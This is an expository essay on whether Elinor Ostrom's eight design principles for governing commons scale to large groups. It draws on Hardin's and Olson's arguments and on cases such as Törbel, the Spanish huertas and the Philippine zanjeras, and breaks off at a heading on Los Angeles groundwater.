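# Ostrom's Design Principles for Commons and Whether They Scale to Very Large Groups

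## Shared resources, free riding and what "scale" means

Elinor Ostrom (1933–2012), an American political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, spent much of her career studying how people manage shared resources. Her design principles are eight features she found in communities whose members had looked after a pasture, forest, fishery or irrigation system together for generations without selling it off or handing it to the state. They include clear boundaries and a layered organization in which small groups sit inside larger ones. Ostrom offered the principles as a description of regularities among communities that lasted, not as a blueprint.

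Most of those communities were small. Whether the same features could hold among millions of people is contested, because Garrett Hardin's argument about overuse and Mancur Olson's about group size give reasons to doubt that people can organize themselves without a state or private owners, especially in large numbers.

### Four kinds of goods

Ostrom's principles concern common-pool resources. Two properties distinguish these from other goods: how hard it is to keep people from using them, and how much one person's use takes away from everyone else, which she called subtractability. In her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, Elinor Ostrom (2009) traced how this classification developed. In 1954 Paul Samuelson had only private and public goods. In 1965 James Buchanan added club goods, which members enjoy together while keeping outsiders out. In 1977 Ostrom and her husband Vincent added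 common-pool resources, renamed club goods "toll goods", and treated both properties as matters of degree.

| | High subtractability | Low subtractability |
|---|---|---|
| **Hard to exclude people** | Common-pool resources: fisheries, forests, groundwater, irrigation systems | Public goods: national defence, knowledge, weather forecasts |
| **Easy to exclude people** | Private goods: food, clothing, cars | Club or toll goods: theatres, private clubs, daycare centres |

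A common-pool resource, such as a sea fishery, can be used up like a private good, but it is hard to keep people from using it. Fish that one boat lands are gone for the rest, yet fencing off the sea is impractical. Users can take too much, and they can also leave upkeep and policing to their neighbours. The latter is free riding, which means enjoying a shared benefit without contributing one's share. Public goods such as weather forecasts also suffer from free riding, but not from overuse, because one person's use leaves no less for others.

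### Hardin's pasture

In *The Tragedy of the Commons*, the ecologist Garrett Hardin (1968) used a shared pasture to make a point about his main subject, human population. William Forster Lloyd, a political economist at Oxford, had already used the example in the early 1830s, when he asked why the cattle on English commons were "so puny and stunted". Hardin repeated the question in an encyclopedia entry on Econlib.

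Hardin made the argument in a passage headed *Tragedy of Freedom in a Commons*, using the example of a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds one animal keeps all the proceeds of its sale, a gain of nearly +1. The extra grazing damages the pasture, but all the herdsmen share that damage, so his own loss is only a fraction of −1. He therefore keeps adding animals, and so does everyone else. Hardin concluded that "freedom in a commons brings ruin to all."

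Hardin did not specify what fraction of the damage each herdsman bears, but that fraction matters a good deal to the question of group size. Suppose an extra animal brings its owner 1 unit of benefit and does 3 units of damage, shared equally among the herdsmen. With thirty herdsmen, the owner bears 0.1 units of damage and gains 0.9 overall, while the group as a whole loses 2. With only two, he would bear 1.5 units, more than the animal brings him, so he would leave it at home.

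Hardin's remedy for population growth was "mutual coercion mutually agreed upon". He regarded the American national parks as another pasture open to all, and the choices he listed were to sell them or to keep them public and ration entry by auction, merit, lottery or queue.

The pasture in Hardin's story has no defined group of users and no rules. Scholars now call that condition open access, and use "commons" for a shared resource together with the group and rules that govern it. Dietz, Ostrom and Stern (2003) argued in *The Struggle to Govern the Commons* that Hardin oversimplified in two ways. He treated central government and private property as the only arrangements that could last, and he assumed that users caught in the dilemma could not find a way out themselves. Many groups had found one, including herders on the commons from which he took his metaphor. Dietz and colleagues also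 noted that self-government does not always work, and that private and state ownership have failed too.

Dietz and colleagues compared two fisheries in Maine. Through their own institutions, lobster fishers had strongly influenced the rules that restricted their fishing, and they complied at very high rates. Fishers of ground fish (cod and its relatives) faced top-down rules based on models they did not find credible. Their compliance was fairly low, and the inshore fishery degraded. Dietz and colleagues concluded that the lobster rules had prevented a collapse but probably had not caused the steep rise in catches after 1986. The two fisheries also differ in species, so the rules may explain only part of the contrast.

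They concluded from research of this kind that governing is easier under five conditions: people can monitor the resource and its use at low cost; the resource, the population, the technology and the economy change at a moderate pace; users meet face to face and know one another through dense networks; users can keep outsiders away at low cost; and users themselves support monitoring and enforcement. They added that few places in the world meet all five.

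### Olson on the size of groups

Hardin's herdsmen fail by taking too much. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson asked why people with a common interest fail to contribute to it, and he gave group size as the main reason. He argued that people may not organize even if they are all rational and agree completely about the goal, because each would like the others to contribute and will enjoy the result whether or not he has contributed. Social scientists of his day mostly assumed that such people would organize, much as a single person pursues his own interest.

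His argument centers on an inequality. Let *V* be the gain to the whole group, *C* the cost of providing the good, and *F* the fraction of the gain that goes to one member. That member profits from providing the good alone only if *F* × *V* > *C*, or equivalently *F* > *C*/*V*.

Suppose a contribution costs one member 10 and yields 1,000, which all *n* members of the group share equally. The contributor gets back 1,000/*n*, which is more than 10 only if *n* is below 100. In a group of 50, he gets back 20 and gains 10. In a group of 100, he breaks even. In a group of 10,000, he gets back 0.10 and loses 9.90, although the group as a whole gains 990. If every member contributes and each contribution yields another 1,000, each member ends up 990 better off, whatever the size of the group. But in a group of 100 or more, no member gains from his own contribution.

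Inequality within the group weakens this result. If one landowner among 10,000 people receives a tenth of the benefit, he gains 100 from contributing 10, so he will pay alone while the others free ride. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small. The group still gets too little of the good, because the landowner stops paying once the next unit is worth less to him than it costs.

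Olson distinguished small groups from large ones by whether members notice when one of them stops paying, not by a specific number. In a small group they may notice and react, so the group may or may not act on its shared interest. In what he called a latent group, nobody notices or reacts, and the shared interest alone does not lead anyone to contribute. The costs of bargaining and of running an organization also grow with membership. A latent group therefore needs what he called selective incentives, rewards or penalties for individuals that depend on whether they contribute. He used the state as his test case, pointing out that despite the force of patriotism, no major modern state has supported itself on voluntary payments instead of taxes. He thought the argument also applied to altruists, since someone who wants his sacrifice to help others will not make one too small to have a noticeable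 effect, such as fighting a flood with a pail.

Olson's argument has weak points, some of which he saw himself. The threshold of 100 depends on dividing a fixed sum. If a good costs little and each person enjoys the whole of it, one person may find it worth buying however many others also benefit, and the large group then gets at least a small amount. Olson admitted this possibility in a footnote but dismissed it as "empirically trivial". He also doubted the economist Jerome Rothenberg's suggestion that groups could create noticeability where size had destroyed it, because he knew of no group that had done much to achieve this beyond improving information. Ostrom's work challenges Olson's most strongly here, because members of the communities she studied did monitor one another, and better information about who is cheating may be most of what a group needs.

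Olson's most important concession concerns social pressure. Friends can shame or exclude a shirker, which makes social pressure a selective incentive, but it works only among people who know each other. Olson allowed one way for it to reach a large group, which is for the group to be "federal", or made up of small groups that each have a reason to join the others. If the central body provides some service to the small groups, they may in turn press their own members to contribute to the goals of the whole. This idea is close to what Ostrom called nested enterprises when she published her principles 25 years later.

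Olson's concession about federations is narrow, because the small groups within them have to go on existing as small groups. He rejected the sociologist George Homans's argument that civilization could survive by keeping some features of the small group. Olson thought a large group could not save itself by copying small-group methods, since a small group succeeds partly because its members have a stake big enough to act on, and members of a large group lack that from the beginning.

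### Four things "scaling up" can mean

Someone who asks whether Ostrom's principles scale may mean any of four changes, and evidence about one is weak evidence about the others.

A group can scale by taking in more members, as when a fishing cooperative grows from 80 boats to 8,000 under one set of rules and one committee. Olson's argument applies fully to this kind of growth, and the face-to-face contact that Dietz and colleagues listed among their conditions is lost first.

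Groups may instead join together without growing, but the body that joins them can be too large. A million people in groups of 50 make 20,000 groups, and an assembly of 20,000 delegates is itself a latent group. Combining those groups by fifties gives 400 bodies, and combining those by fifties gives 8. A few layers can therefore include a very large population, but each layer must offer the one below it some reason to belong, as Olson's federation had to.

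A larger resource does not necessarily have more users, since a few industrial fleets can deplete an ocean fishery. With a large resource, damage often appears far from its cause, monitoring gets harder, and totals can hide local problems. Dietz and colleagues describe this happening with northern cod. Canada took control of the waters out to 200 miles in 1977, and during the 1980s its fishery scientists believed the stocks were recovering. The government therefore set generous catch limits and subsidized new vessels. The scientists had treated several distinct cod populations as one stock and relied on landings from the offshore fleet. Inshore fishers, who were catching ever smaller fish, doubted the estimates. The fishery collapsed, and the government had to stop all fishing for northern cod.

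Finally, the good may be of a different kind. Olson distinguished inclusive collective goods, whose supply expands with the group, from exclusive ones, whose benefit is fixed in amount. A group seeking an inclusive good welcomes newcomers and can tolerate some people who do not cooperate. With an exclusive good, members lose whatever an outsider takes, so nearly everyone has to take part, and each can hold out for better terms. Olson's example was a price cartel. A fishery is similar, because a boat outside the agreement can catch the fish that members spare.

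Ostrom's communities mostly governed subtractable resources, so their rules had to limit how much people took. With a public good, the main task is to get people to contribute, and rules that suit one task may not suit the other. How a good is classified can also depend on who uses it. In Olson's example, a parade is a collective good for people in the tall buildings along the route and a private good for those who must buy a seat in the stands. Elinor Ostrom counted the global atmosphere as a common-pool resource. Its capacity to absorb emissions is limited, but one person's enjoyment of a stable climate leaves no less of it for others.

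### Nested and polycentric governance

Joining governing bodies can mean two things. Nested enterprises organize governing tasks in several layers, with small groups inside larger ones. Polycentric governance has many formally independent decision-making centres that take account of one another, whether or not they form layers.

*The Organization of Government in Metropolitan Areas* (Vincent Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren, 1961) introduced the polycentric idea to the study of government. In the American metropolitan areas it discussed, counties, cities, special districts and state and federal agencies all governed parts of the same region. Critics called this a "crazy-quilt pattern" and wanted a single dominant centre, which the article named "Gargantua". The article replied that "many centers of decision making that are formally independent of each other" might still work as a coherent system.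 Whether they do in a given case is an empirical question, which depends on whether the units take each other into account as competitors, make contracts and cooperate, or turn to a central mechanism to settle their conflicts.

Vincent Ostrom (1972), in *Polycentricity*, credited the word "polycentric" to earlier work by Michael Polanyi, who had written of a "spontaneous" order in which many elements adjust to one another within a general system of rules. Ostrom admitted that the 1961 article had seriously neglected those general rules. He argued that a polycentric system should perform well when the size of each unit matches the reach of the good it provides, units cooperate on joint tasks, and there is some arrangement for resolving conflicts between them.

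Layering and polycentricity do not imply each other. A ministry with regional and district offices is layered but not polycentric, because its centre can overrule every office. Two neighbouring towns with separate police forces, each free to hire the other's services, are polycentric but have no layers. Elinor Ostrom's nested enterprises are both layered and polycentric, as long as the small groups keep real authority.

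Elinor Ostrom had evidence from policing that having many decision-making centres need not be wasteful. In the 1970s she and her colleagues studied 80 American metropolitan areas and rarely found more than one department providing the same service to the same citizens. Areas with many independent departments had higher technical efficiency in direct services, while a small number of providers did better for radio communication and crime laboratories. The efficient size therefore varied with the task, which is consistent with Vincent Ostrom's conditions. But all these departments shared a national constitution and courts to settle disputes, and groups of countries have nothing comparable.

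Vincent Ostrom (1991), in *The Meaning of American Federalism*, took up that difficulty through Alexander Hamilton's argument that the first American confederation failed to be a government because its Congress could not enforce its own resolutions. Hamilton held that each unit, large or small, must be able to apply its laws to individuals. A wider body that can address only its member bodies depends on their goodwill. Vincent Ostrom saw the European Community acquiring some attributes of a federal government but classed the United Nations as an organization of states.

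## The eight principles and the cases they came from

The villages and irrigation societies that Elinor Ostrom studied looked even weaker than the confederation Hamilton criticized. No outside authority helped enforce their rules day to day, yet their members mostly followed them, in some places for centuries. The eight design principles came out of Ostrom's attempt to explain how they managed this in *Governing the Commons* (1990).

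### How Ostrom found the principles

Ostrom worked mainly from other people's fieldwork. Colleagues at Indiana University gathered references to nearly 1,000 case studies, and later almost 5,000, by anthropologists, historians, foresters and others who rarely cited anyone outside their own discipline or region. Her group picked a much smaller set of these that drew on long fieldwork and described the resource, its users, their rules and the results.

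Ostrom restricted the book to resources inside a single country that affected between 50 and 15,000 people, who depended on them heavily for their income. The resources had to be renewable and scarce. Users could seriously harm one another but not outsiders, which ruled out pollution that affects other people. She compared herself to a biologist who studies a process in the simplest organism that shows it clearly, and she admitted that the effort to organize might be "somewhat exaggerated" in such places. She also stressed that the cases were not a random sample. They show that groups of this size can govern themselves, but not how often they succeed, and they are not direct evidence about larger populations.

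In a chapter in Ingram and Hong's *Property Rights and Land Policies* (2009), Ostrom recalled that she had first searched for particular rules that the long-lived institutions shared. After weeks of reading and statistical work, she had found none. One Swiss village might ration pasture by the number of cows a family could feed through the winter, another by the land it owned, another by its shares in a cooperative. She then looked for regularities in what the different rules achieved, and called these design principles. She did not assume that the farmers had these principles in mind, just as a fine painter may never have studied the principles of painting. She also checked the failures for the same features, because a feature common to successes and failures would explain neither.

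### Commons that lasted and commons that failed

The youngest of the successful institutions was more than 100 years old and the oldest more than 1,000. Over that time, users had changed the working rules through procedures they already accepted.

Törbel, a Swiss mountain village of about 600 people, formed an association in 1483 to regulate its alpine pasture, forest and waste land. Ostrom drew on the anthropologist Robert Netting, who found that the villagers had owned private fields alongside the common land for at least five centuries, so they knew the alternative and kept common ownership where it suited the land. Margaret McKean estimated that Japanese villages once held about 12 million hectares of forest and mountain meadow in common, and she had not found one that suffered ecological destruction while still a commons. In eastern Spain, farmers ran the *huertas*, irrigated districts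 around Valencia, Murcia, Orihuela and Alicante. Eighty-four irrigators from two Valencian canals met in a monastery in 1435 to approve formal regulations, some of which put much older customs into writing. In the northern Philippines, farmers formed irrigation societies called *zanjeras*, which Spanish priests mentioned as early as 1630. Landless tenants founded some of them, building canals in return for the right to farm part of the newly watered land.

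The failures included two Turkish fisheries. At Bodrum, about 400 fishers in six rival groups crowded the fishing grounds until the fleet earned less than it spent, and in the Bay of Izmir, 1,800 fishers had too many boats for the available fish. In San Bernardino County, California, a water agency treated a region with fifteen groundwater basins as a single basin, and its lawsuit to settle everyone's rights at once stopped in 1974 after years of political fighting. At Mawelle in Sri Lanka, about 300 fishers had an ingenious system for taking turns, but they used far too many nets.

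Group size alone does not separate the successes from the failures. Mawelle and Bodrum, which failed, were much smaller than Murcia, where 13,300 farms shared one river's water. But Murcia's farmers belonged to about 30 irrigation communities, averaging roughly 440 farms each. Ostrom also counted the size of the Turkish groups among the causes of their failure, along with their conflicting interests and their lack of a cheap forum for reaching enforceable agreements.

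Seven of the principles describe all the successful cases, and the eighth describes the larger and more complicated ones. Ostrom uses "appropriation" to mean taking from the resource and "provision" to mean building or maintaining it.

| Ostrom's name for the principle | What it means |
|---|---|
| Clearly defined boundaries | The resource has known limits, and so does the group entitled to draw on it |
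| Congruence between appropriation and provision rules and local conditions | Limits on when, where, how and how much people take suit the place and match what they must contribute |
| Collective-choice arrangements | Most people affected by the working rules can take part in changing them |
| Monitoring | Those who check the resource and its users are users themselves or answer to them |
| Graduated sanctions | Penalties for breaking rules depend on the seriousness and context of the offence |
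| Conflict-resolution mechanisms | Users and officials can settle disputes quickly, cheaply and locally |
| Minimal recognition of rights to organize | Outside governments do not challenge the users' right to make their own institutions |
| Nested enterprises | Where the resource is part of a larger system, people organize all these tasks in several layers |

### Who may take, how much, and who decides

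If anyone may use a commons, users who hold back or do repairs cannot expect to benefit from their effort. They stop caring about the future, and even where they could have cooperated for generations, their best move is to take as much as they can now. Under Törbel's articles of 1483, an outsider who bought land in the village gained no share in the alp unless the existing members admitted him.

Mawelle's beach had room for only two half-mile nets at a time, and the net owners rotated through the good and bad positions in a fixed sequence. The anthropologist Paul Alexander saw no dispute about that sequence in two years, although three men were murdered during his stay. But the fishers could not close the fishery to new nets, and the number kept growing. They owned 100 when 20 or 30 would have been enough, and the average net was used only seven times in 1971. Some fishers asked officials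 to enforce a national limit on nets, and others persuaded the officials not to.

A closed group can still ruin its own resource, so members also need limits on what each of them takes. The four huertas are fairly close together but set these limits differently. Alicante has had a large dam since 1594, and its irrigators can find out how much water is stored. They trade scrip for hours and minutes of water, partly at a Sunday auction. Valencia had no such storage until the twentieth century. Each farmer there takes what his crops need when his turn comes, as long as he wastes none, so he can be fairly sure of the amount but not of the day. Murcia is drier, and each farmer there gets a fixed time slot with no guarantee of how much water will flow during it.

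The same principle ties what people receive to what they contribute. In a Philippine federation of nine zanjeras, the three that supplied 48 per cent of the labour and materials received 55 per cent of the water, the three that supplied 30 per cent received 25 per cent, and the three that supplied 22 per cent received 20 per cent. Robert Siy, who studied the federation, showed that a different division would have raised total output, but when he asked members about their main irrigation problems, none complained about how the water was shared. Ostrom took the members' sense of fairness seriously because the system depended on their labour, and a more efficient division might have led them to withdraw it.

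Rules fit a place better when the people who live with them can change them. In Ingram and Hong, Ostrom cited a comparison by Ambika Gautam and Ganesh Shivakoti of two forests in Nepal whose users had similar social and economic circumstances. At Jyalachitti, the government handed a badly degraded forest to a user group in 1992. The group wrote its own harvesting rules, and much of the forest grew back. At Dhulikhel, a district office still ran the forest, users had no way to express a view on the rules, and the forest was getting worse. The two groups also differed in how they punished offenders and settled quarrels, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of having a say.

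### Who pays for the watching

Farmers who readily vote for a rule can lose a crop by keeping it in a dry month, so somebody has to watch for violations. Theory predicted a second failure here. The social theorist Jon Elster argued that punishing a shirker almost always leaves the punisher worse off, while the benefit spreads thinly over the whole group. Punishment is then a public good too, and each member would rather leave it to the others. Rewarding punishers doesn't solve the problem, since somebody must supply the rewards. Yet in all the long-lived cases, Ostrom found users watching one another. She concluded that watching must be less of a burden than theorists had assumed, or benefit the watcher more, or both.

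Taking turns at irrigation makes it easier for farmers to monitor each other. When two neighbours draw water from a canal one after the other, the first would like to run past the end of his turn, and the second would like to start early. In Valencia, a farmer who is not ready to open his gate when the water arrives must wait for the next rotation, so the second farmer is already at the canal as the first one finishes. Each can see whether the other keeps to his turn, and this deters both from cheating. Monitoring takes them no extra effort because they are already there to water their fields.

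Olson's inequality shows why fixed time slots encourage farmers to monitor one another. A member acts alone only if *F* × *V* > *C*, where *F* is his share of the group's benefit, *V* is the total benefit, and *C* is his cost. Suppose 100 farmers share a canal, an overrun destroys crops worth 50, and an evening's watching costs 2. If the loss falls evenly on all 100, a farmer would spend 2 to save himself 0.50, so he stays at home. With fixed time slots, the overrun takes water directly from the next farmer in line. By watching, he saves nearly the whole 50, and he spends almost nothing because he is already at the canal. His calculation would be the same with 10,000 farmers on the canal.

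Users who write their own rules can choose ones that are easy to check. The Japanese villages closed their mountains except on set days, so anyone found there on another day was breaking a rule. In one village, on opening day, each group's fodder cutters lined up at one end of their zone and advanced in step with their sickles. They did this partly for safety, but it also meant that nobody could cut more than his share unseen. At Törbel, someone already had to count the cows each family sent up the mountain, because that number decided how much cheese the family would get in autumn, and villagers could use the same count to see who had sent too many.

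Monitoring also brought rewards. Törbel's official kept half of the fines he levied, and in the Spanish huerta of Castellón an accuser received a third. Japanese villages hired "detectives" who patrolled on horseback and could demand cash and sake from intruders for their own enjoyment. In some villages this was among the most prestigious jobs open to a young man. The guards were supervised too. Valencia's ditch-riders answered to a syndic, the elected head of the canal, who could lose his post if the farmers thought the water was unfairly shared. The farmers along the canal also kept watch, so monitoring continued even if a guard grew lazy.

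Ostrom added a less obvious reward for watching. Many people will follow a costly rule as long as most others do, but they hate being the only one who does, so they need to know what the others are doing. Catching a thief benefits the whole group. Earlier theory counted the effort as wasted if the watcher caught nobody, but he has learned that his neighbours are keeping the rule and that he can safely go on keeping it too. Ostrom inferred from the farmers' behaviour that this was part of why they watched.

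Ostrom called this behaviour "quasi-voluntary" compliance, a term from Margaret Levi's work on taxation. Levi used it for cases where most people choose to pay but know that the state will coerce those it catches cheating. The coercion matters mainly because it assures honest taxpayers that others are paying. In Levi's account a ruler normally does the coercing, whereas Ostrom's users coerced one another. Each in effect promised to keep the rules, except in dire emergencies, if the others made and kept the same promise.

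The exception for emergencies sets Ostrom's account apart from the game theory of the time. In the models she had in mind, players cooperate until somebody defects, and then everyone defects for good. She had never seen a commons work that way. During the depression of the 1930s, nearly everyone in the Japanese village of Yamanoka was sneaking out at night to cut forbidden trees, and nearly everyone knew it. Inspectors kept quiet out of sympathy, the thieves limited what they took, and the commons survived. During a drought at Shiwa, another Japanese village, everyone, including the guards, was so tempted to break the dikes that all the adult men patrolled together every night until the drought ended. How much cheating a village could tolerate depended on how much damage one cheat could do.

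### Small fines

Let *C* be what a farmer gains by keeping to his turn, *B* what he gains by stealing water, and *S* the penalty if someone catches him. A guard deters him only if *C* > *B* − *S*. In a dry season *B* could be an entire crop, so we would expect the fines to have been ruinous.

The fines charged in Castellón were a few pennies at most, although the authorized penalties were high. They varied with the offence, the state of the economy and probably the offender's means. The historian Thomas Glick studied the surviving books of fines, which cover 1443 and 1486. They record 441 fines in the first year and 499 in the second, more than one a day. Guards brought about two-thirds of the cases and farmers about a third. In 42 per cent of the cases, the offender was clearly trying to take water he had no right to.

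Ostrom used these figures to estimate how often people stole water. Castellón had about 1,000 households, and if the water came round every two weeks, each had about 25 chances a year to take it illegally. That makes 25,000 chances against some 200 recorded thefts, or 0.8 per cent. The guards must have missed some, but even quadrupling the figure, as she allowed, leaves it near 3 per cent. If they caught only one theft in ten, it would be 8 per cent. The estimate is rough, but one would expect far more theft if people simply weighed the costs and benefits.

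A small fine could work because the money was a minor part of the penalty. Being caught ended the theft and damaged the offender's name among people he would deal with for the rest of his life. He also learned that others who tried the same would probably be caught, which gave him a reason to trust the system. A heavy fine on a normally honest man who had panicked over a dying crop would have bred resentment. Two-thirds of the people fined at Castellón in a given year did not appear in the book again, which fits this account, though some may only have become more careful not to get caught.

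Penalties rose for those who persisted. The Japanese villages could confiscate an offender's harvest, tools and horse, and in the worst cases they ostracized or banished him. They could also be lenient. A detective in Hirano once found thirty people, including heads of leading households, on the closed mountain cutting poles for their vegetables because they thought the headman had set the opening day too late. Their penalty was a donation to the village school. In her chapter in Ingram and Hong, Ostrom describes seeing a cow penned in the middle of a village in the hills of Nepal because its owner had ignored a warning about the irrigation rules. Everyone who walked past knew whose cow it was, and the village council handed out its milk until he paid a modest fee.

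### Courts, governments and layers

People can disagree about what even a simple rule requires. If every irrigator must send one person for one day to clean the canal, they may dispute whether a nine-year-old counts or whether four hours is a day's work. Unless somebody settles such questions, those who send strong workers start to feel like fools, and before long only children and old people turn up. In Valencia, the syndics of seven canals have met as a water court outside the cathedral on Thursday mornings for centuries. They hear disputes in public, without lawyers, and decide at once. The syndic whose canal is involved takes no part in the decision.

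Outside governments can undo such arrangements without meaning to. Fishing villages in Nova Scotia and Newfoundland had made their own rules about who could fish inshore and how. The Canadian government wanted uniform rules for the whole east coast, including the deep-sea grounds, where it did need to restrict entry. Ostrom feared in 1990 that it would destroy the village rules without putting anything effective in their place. A group that the state does not recognize also has more trouble adapting. As she explained in Ingram and Hong, outvoted members can appeal to the authorities against a new rule, so the group can change its rules only by unanimous consent.

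The last principle, nested enterprises, deals with problems that differ by level. Farmers on a side channel have to agree on turns, while the canal organizations have to divide the river, and rules for one level don't solve the other's problem. After hearing disputes, Valencia's syndics could sit as a second tribunal to decide when all seven canals should switch to low-water procedures. Irrigators in the Spanish huertas had three or four levels of organization, nested within local, regional and national government.

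### What the mechanisms need

Several of these mechanisms work only in small groups. The owner of the Nepalese cow is embarrassed only if passers-by recognize it, and a guard can let off an honest man in trouble only if he knows the man and his circumstances. The villagers of Yamanoka could tell that their neighbours were desperate, not greedy.

Other principles work only when people expect to keep dealing with each other for a long time. The farmers in the lasting cases worked the same plots year after year and expected their children to inherit them, so a good reputation was worth more to them than stolen water. Conditional compliance also depends on this, because a promise to cooperate as long as others do means little among people who will not meet again.

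Users had a reason to do the work because they depended on the resource. In 1980 the average working member of the Philippine federation owed about 39 days of unpaid labour, some of it dangerous, because the river destroyed the dam at least once a year. Attendance was about 94 per cent. Many landless people nearby would gladly have taken a member's place, so expulsion was a serious threat.

Turn-taking depends less on any of these. It works as well on a long canal as on a short one, if the person harmed by a violation is next to the person who commits it. It fails where the harm spreads evenly over everyone, because then no one is next in line. Guards who are paid a share of the fines and courts that decide on the spot can also serve people who have never met.

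Critics have asked why conditions such as small size, similar interests and good leaders are missing from the list. Ostrom answered in Ingram and Hong that these conditions help explain whether people organize, while the principles concern whether an arrangement lasts. The distinction is reasonable, but it means the principles don't explain how a very large group would get started.

### Rigid boundaries and local elites

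In the same chapter, Ostrom discussed an objection by Turner and by Frances Cleaver that a resource's boundaries can be much less clear than the membership of the group that uses it. Herders in dry parts of Africa follow the rain, and a fixed boundary may exclude them from the only grass of the season. Quinn and colleagues reported that village boundaries in Tanzania did not necessarily match ecological ones, and that people from several villages and ethnic groups used overlapping parts of the same range.

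Ostrom replied that a boundary can be clear without being fixed. Most herding peoples have a home territory, a wider area for normal seasons and often a reserve for droughts, and each group knows when it may enter which. She agreed that separating the limits of the group from the limits of the resource would help. Her reply works well where everyone knows whose claim comes first, but less well for the buffer zones that Niamir-Fuller described between some African herding groups, where often nobody managed the land strictly and people negotiated access as the need arose. Calling that a clear boundary stretches the term, and a principle that covers nearly every arrangement does little to distinguish strong ones from weak ones.

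Jean-Philippe Platteau and Jean Ensminger had also pointed out that a few powerful families often make the rules and keep the benefits. Ostrom did not consider such a commons a counterexample, because it fails on two of her principles, collective choice and the match between benefits and costs. That diagnosis is fair, but it does not protect poorer members.

Some of Ostrom's own cases limited who could vote. At Alicante a farmer needed 1.8 hectares to vote in the general assembly, and 63 per cent of the farms were smaller than one hectare, so most farms carried no vote unless their owners held land elsewhere. In some Japanese villages almost all households had political rights, but in others fewer did. These institutions still lasted. Ostrom chose her successes largely because they had endured, and an institution can endure while its larger landowners run it.

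### Why the principles are not a blueprint

In 1990 Ostrom called her list "quite speculative" and declined to claim that the principles were necessary for success. By 2009 she was more confident, and a first coding of 33 later studies had mostly supported the principles. She expected groups that met most of them to be more likely to survive shocks, and groups that met none to fail fairly quickly. She still thought it unlikely that any list could be both necessary and sufficient.

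A blueprint would also have to specify rules, and the successful communities had no rules in common. Ostrom treated these differences as part of the explanation for their success, since Alicante's water auction would be useless on a river with no dam. Planners who copy the principles from outside can satisfy them on paper without making them work in practice. Morrow and Hull found that many donor projects had formally defined boundaries that local users had no means of defending. Every tourist map shows clear limits for Guatemala's Maya Biosphere Reserve, yet almost 80 per cent of the farmers surveyed in one community in its buffer zone knew nothing about the reserve or where it ended. The Ostrom Workshop's *Ostrom Design Principles*, a short summary from the research centre she founded with her husband, calls the principles "best practices", which rather invites the copying she warned against.

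In Ingram and Hong, Ostrom proposed turning each principle into a question for users and officials to work through in their own setting. For monitoring, they would ask who monitors and whether they have good reason to do it well. For nested enterprises, they would ask how to create a system with many layers and centres that can adapt over time. She had no formula for creating one.

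## How small groups were joined into larger ones

Existing federations show how people built such layers without a formula. Groups of users can join one another, as irrigation societies do when they share a dam. They can also work with a government, which may recognize their rights, enforce their agreements or pay some of their costs. Ostrom's eighth principle covers both arrangements. Farmers in the Philippines and eastern Spain mainly joined their groups to one another. Groundwater users around Los Angeles, who had to protect the water under a large modern city, relied much more on courts and public agencies.

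### Nine irrigation societies and one dam

The nine Philippine zanjeras that divide their water roughly according to labour depend on a single dam across the Bacarra-Vintar River, in the north-west of Luzon. It is about 100 metres long and made of bamboo poles, banana leaves, sand and rock. Ostrom, drawing on Robert Siy's study, wrote that most of the societies began separately. The river then changed course and cut some of them off from their intakes. Two of them built a dam and canal together, and wrote a formal agreement when a third joined in 1906. The others joined slowly through the 1950s.

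The smallest unit is the *gunglo*, a team of five to ten members that works on a zanjera's side canals. Each zanjera had between 20 and 73 members in 1980. It elects a head, the *maestro*, along with a secretary, a treasurer and a cook, and runs its own finances. In return for their work, its officials get the use of plots at the far end of the canal, where water arrives last, so they have a personal reason to make sure the water gets there. The nine heads form the federation's board, which decides when to rebuild or repair the dam. In 1980 the federation covered 431 shareholders.

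The zanjeras contribute materials, workers, cooks and food to the federation instead of money, and several hundred people need about a week to rebuild the dam. The five largest zanjeras supply one team each, and the four smaller ones form two teams between them. The teams then divide the dam into seven sections, allowing for the size of each team and the difficulty of the riverbed. They can see each other's progress and compete to finish. Because an unfinished section is obvious even when one idle worker among several hundred might not be, the federation has to watch only seven teams, and each zanjera deals with its own absentees.

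Water sharing in very dry periods works in a similar way. The whole flow goes to the downstream zanjeras for several nights in a row, and their gunglos walk upstream to close the other societies' outlets and guard them.

The farmers built nearly all of this themselves, but they needed legal recognition from the state. The Philippine Water Code of 1976 allowed only individuals and "juridical persons" to hold water rights. The area had a history of lawsuits over water, so in 1978 the members turned their federation into a private corporation that could hold the rights in its own name.

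### The layers of the Spanish huertas

The Spanish farmers organized on a larger scale. In Valencia, the farmers on each of seven canals meet every second or third year to elect their syndic, who must own and farm land on the canal. They also elect an executive committee, with delegates from the canal's main service areas, to decide when to close the canal for maintenance and how to organize the work. The seven syndics act together only on matters that involve more than one canal or need an outside judge.

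| Huerta | Size | Irrigation communities | Who acts for the whole huerta | What they decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valencia | 16,000 hectares, with most farms under one hectare | 7 | The seven syndics | Disputes, and when to adopt low-water rules |
| Murcia | 13,300 farms | About 30 | A yearly assembly of syndics and the commission it elects | Budget and taxes |
| Orihuela | 4,888 farms | 10 | An assembly of syndics every three years and the water magistrate it elects | Much the same as Murcia, with the magistrate as judge |
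| Alicante | 2,400 farms | 1 | A yearly assembly of farmers with at least 1.8 hectares, and a commission of twelve | Budget, taxes and the search for new water |

Murcia has too many canals for every syndic to sit in court. At the start of each year, the names of all the syndics and inspectors go into two bowls, and each month a draw picks five syndics and two inspectors to serve. The mayor presides but votes only to break a tie. In all the huertas, those who receive the most water pay the highest fees. Alicante's community also raises money by auctioning about 90 hours of water that it owns.

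Alicante is a useful comparison because it has no layer of canal communities. Arthur Maass and Raymond Anderson compared how efficiently farmers in the huertas used their inputs, excluding the costs of water and administration. They found Alicante the most efficient and Valencia the least, with Murcia and Orihuela in between. Layers therefore did not make farming more efficient, but the comparison cannot show that they made it less efficient, because Alicante also had a dam and a water market.

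Alicante's dam also brought political trouble. A large structure yields revenue to whoever controls it, and the Spanish crown took over the dam in 1739. The crown returned it in 1840, but farmers did not gain the right to choose their own officers until 1865. The Spanish Civil War interrupted their control again, until 1950. Valencia and Murcia, where farmers had no such dam, saw less interference. Ostrom also credited farmers' independence to the old kingdom of Aragon, whose parliament had won the power to limit the king's legislation by the end of the thirteenth century. In the more centralized Castile, local groups had less room to make their own institutions.

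### The pumping race under Los Angeles

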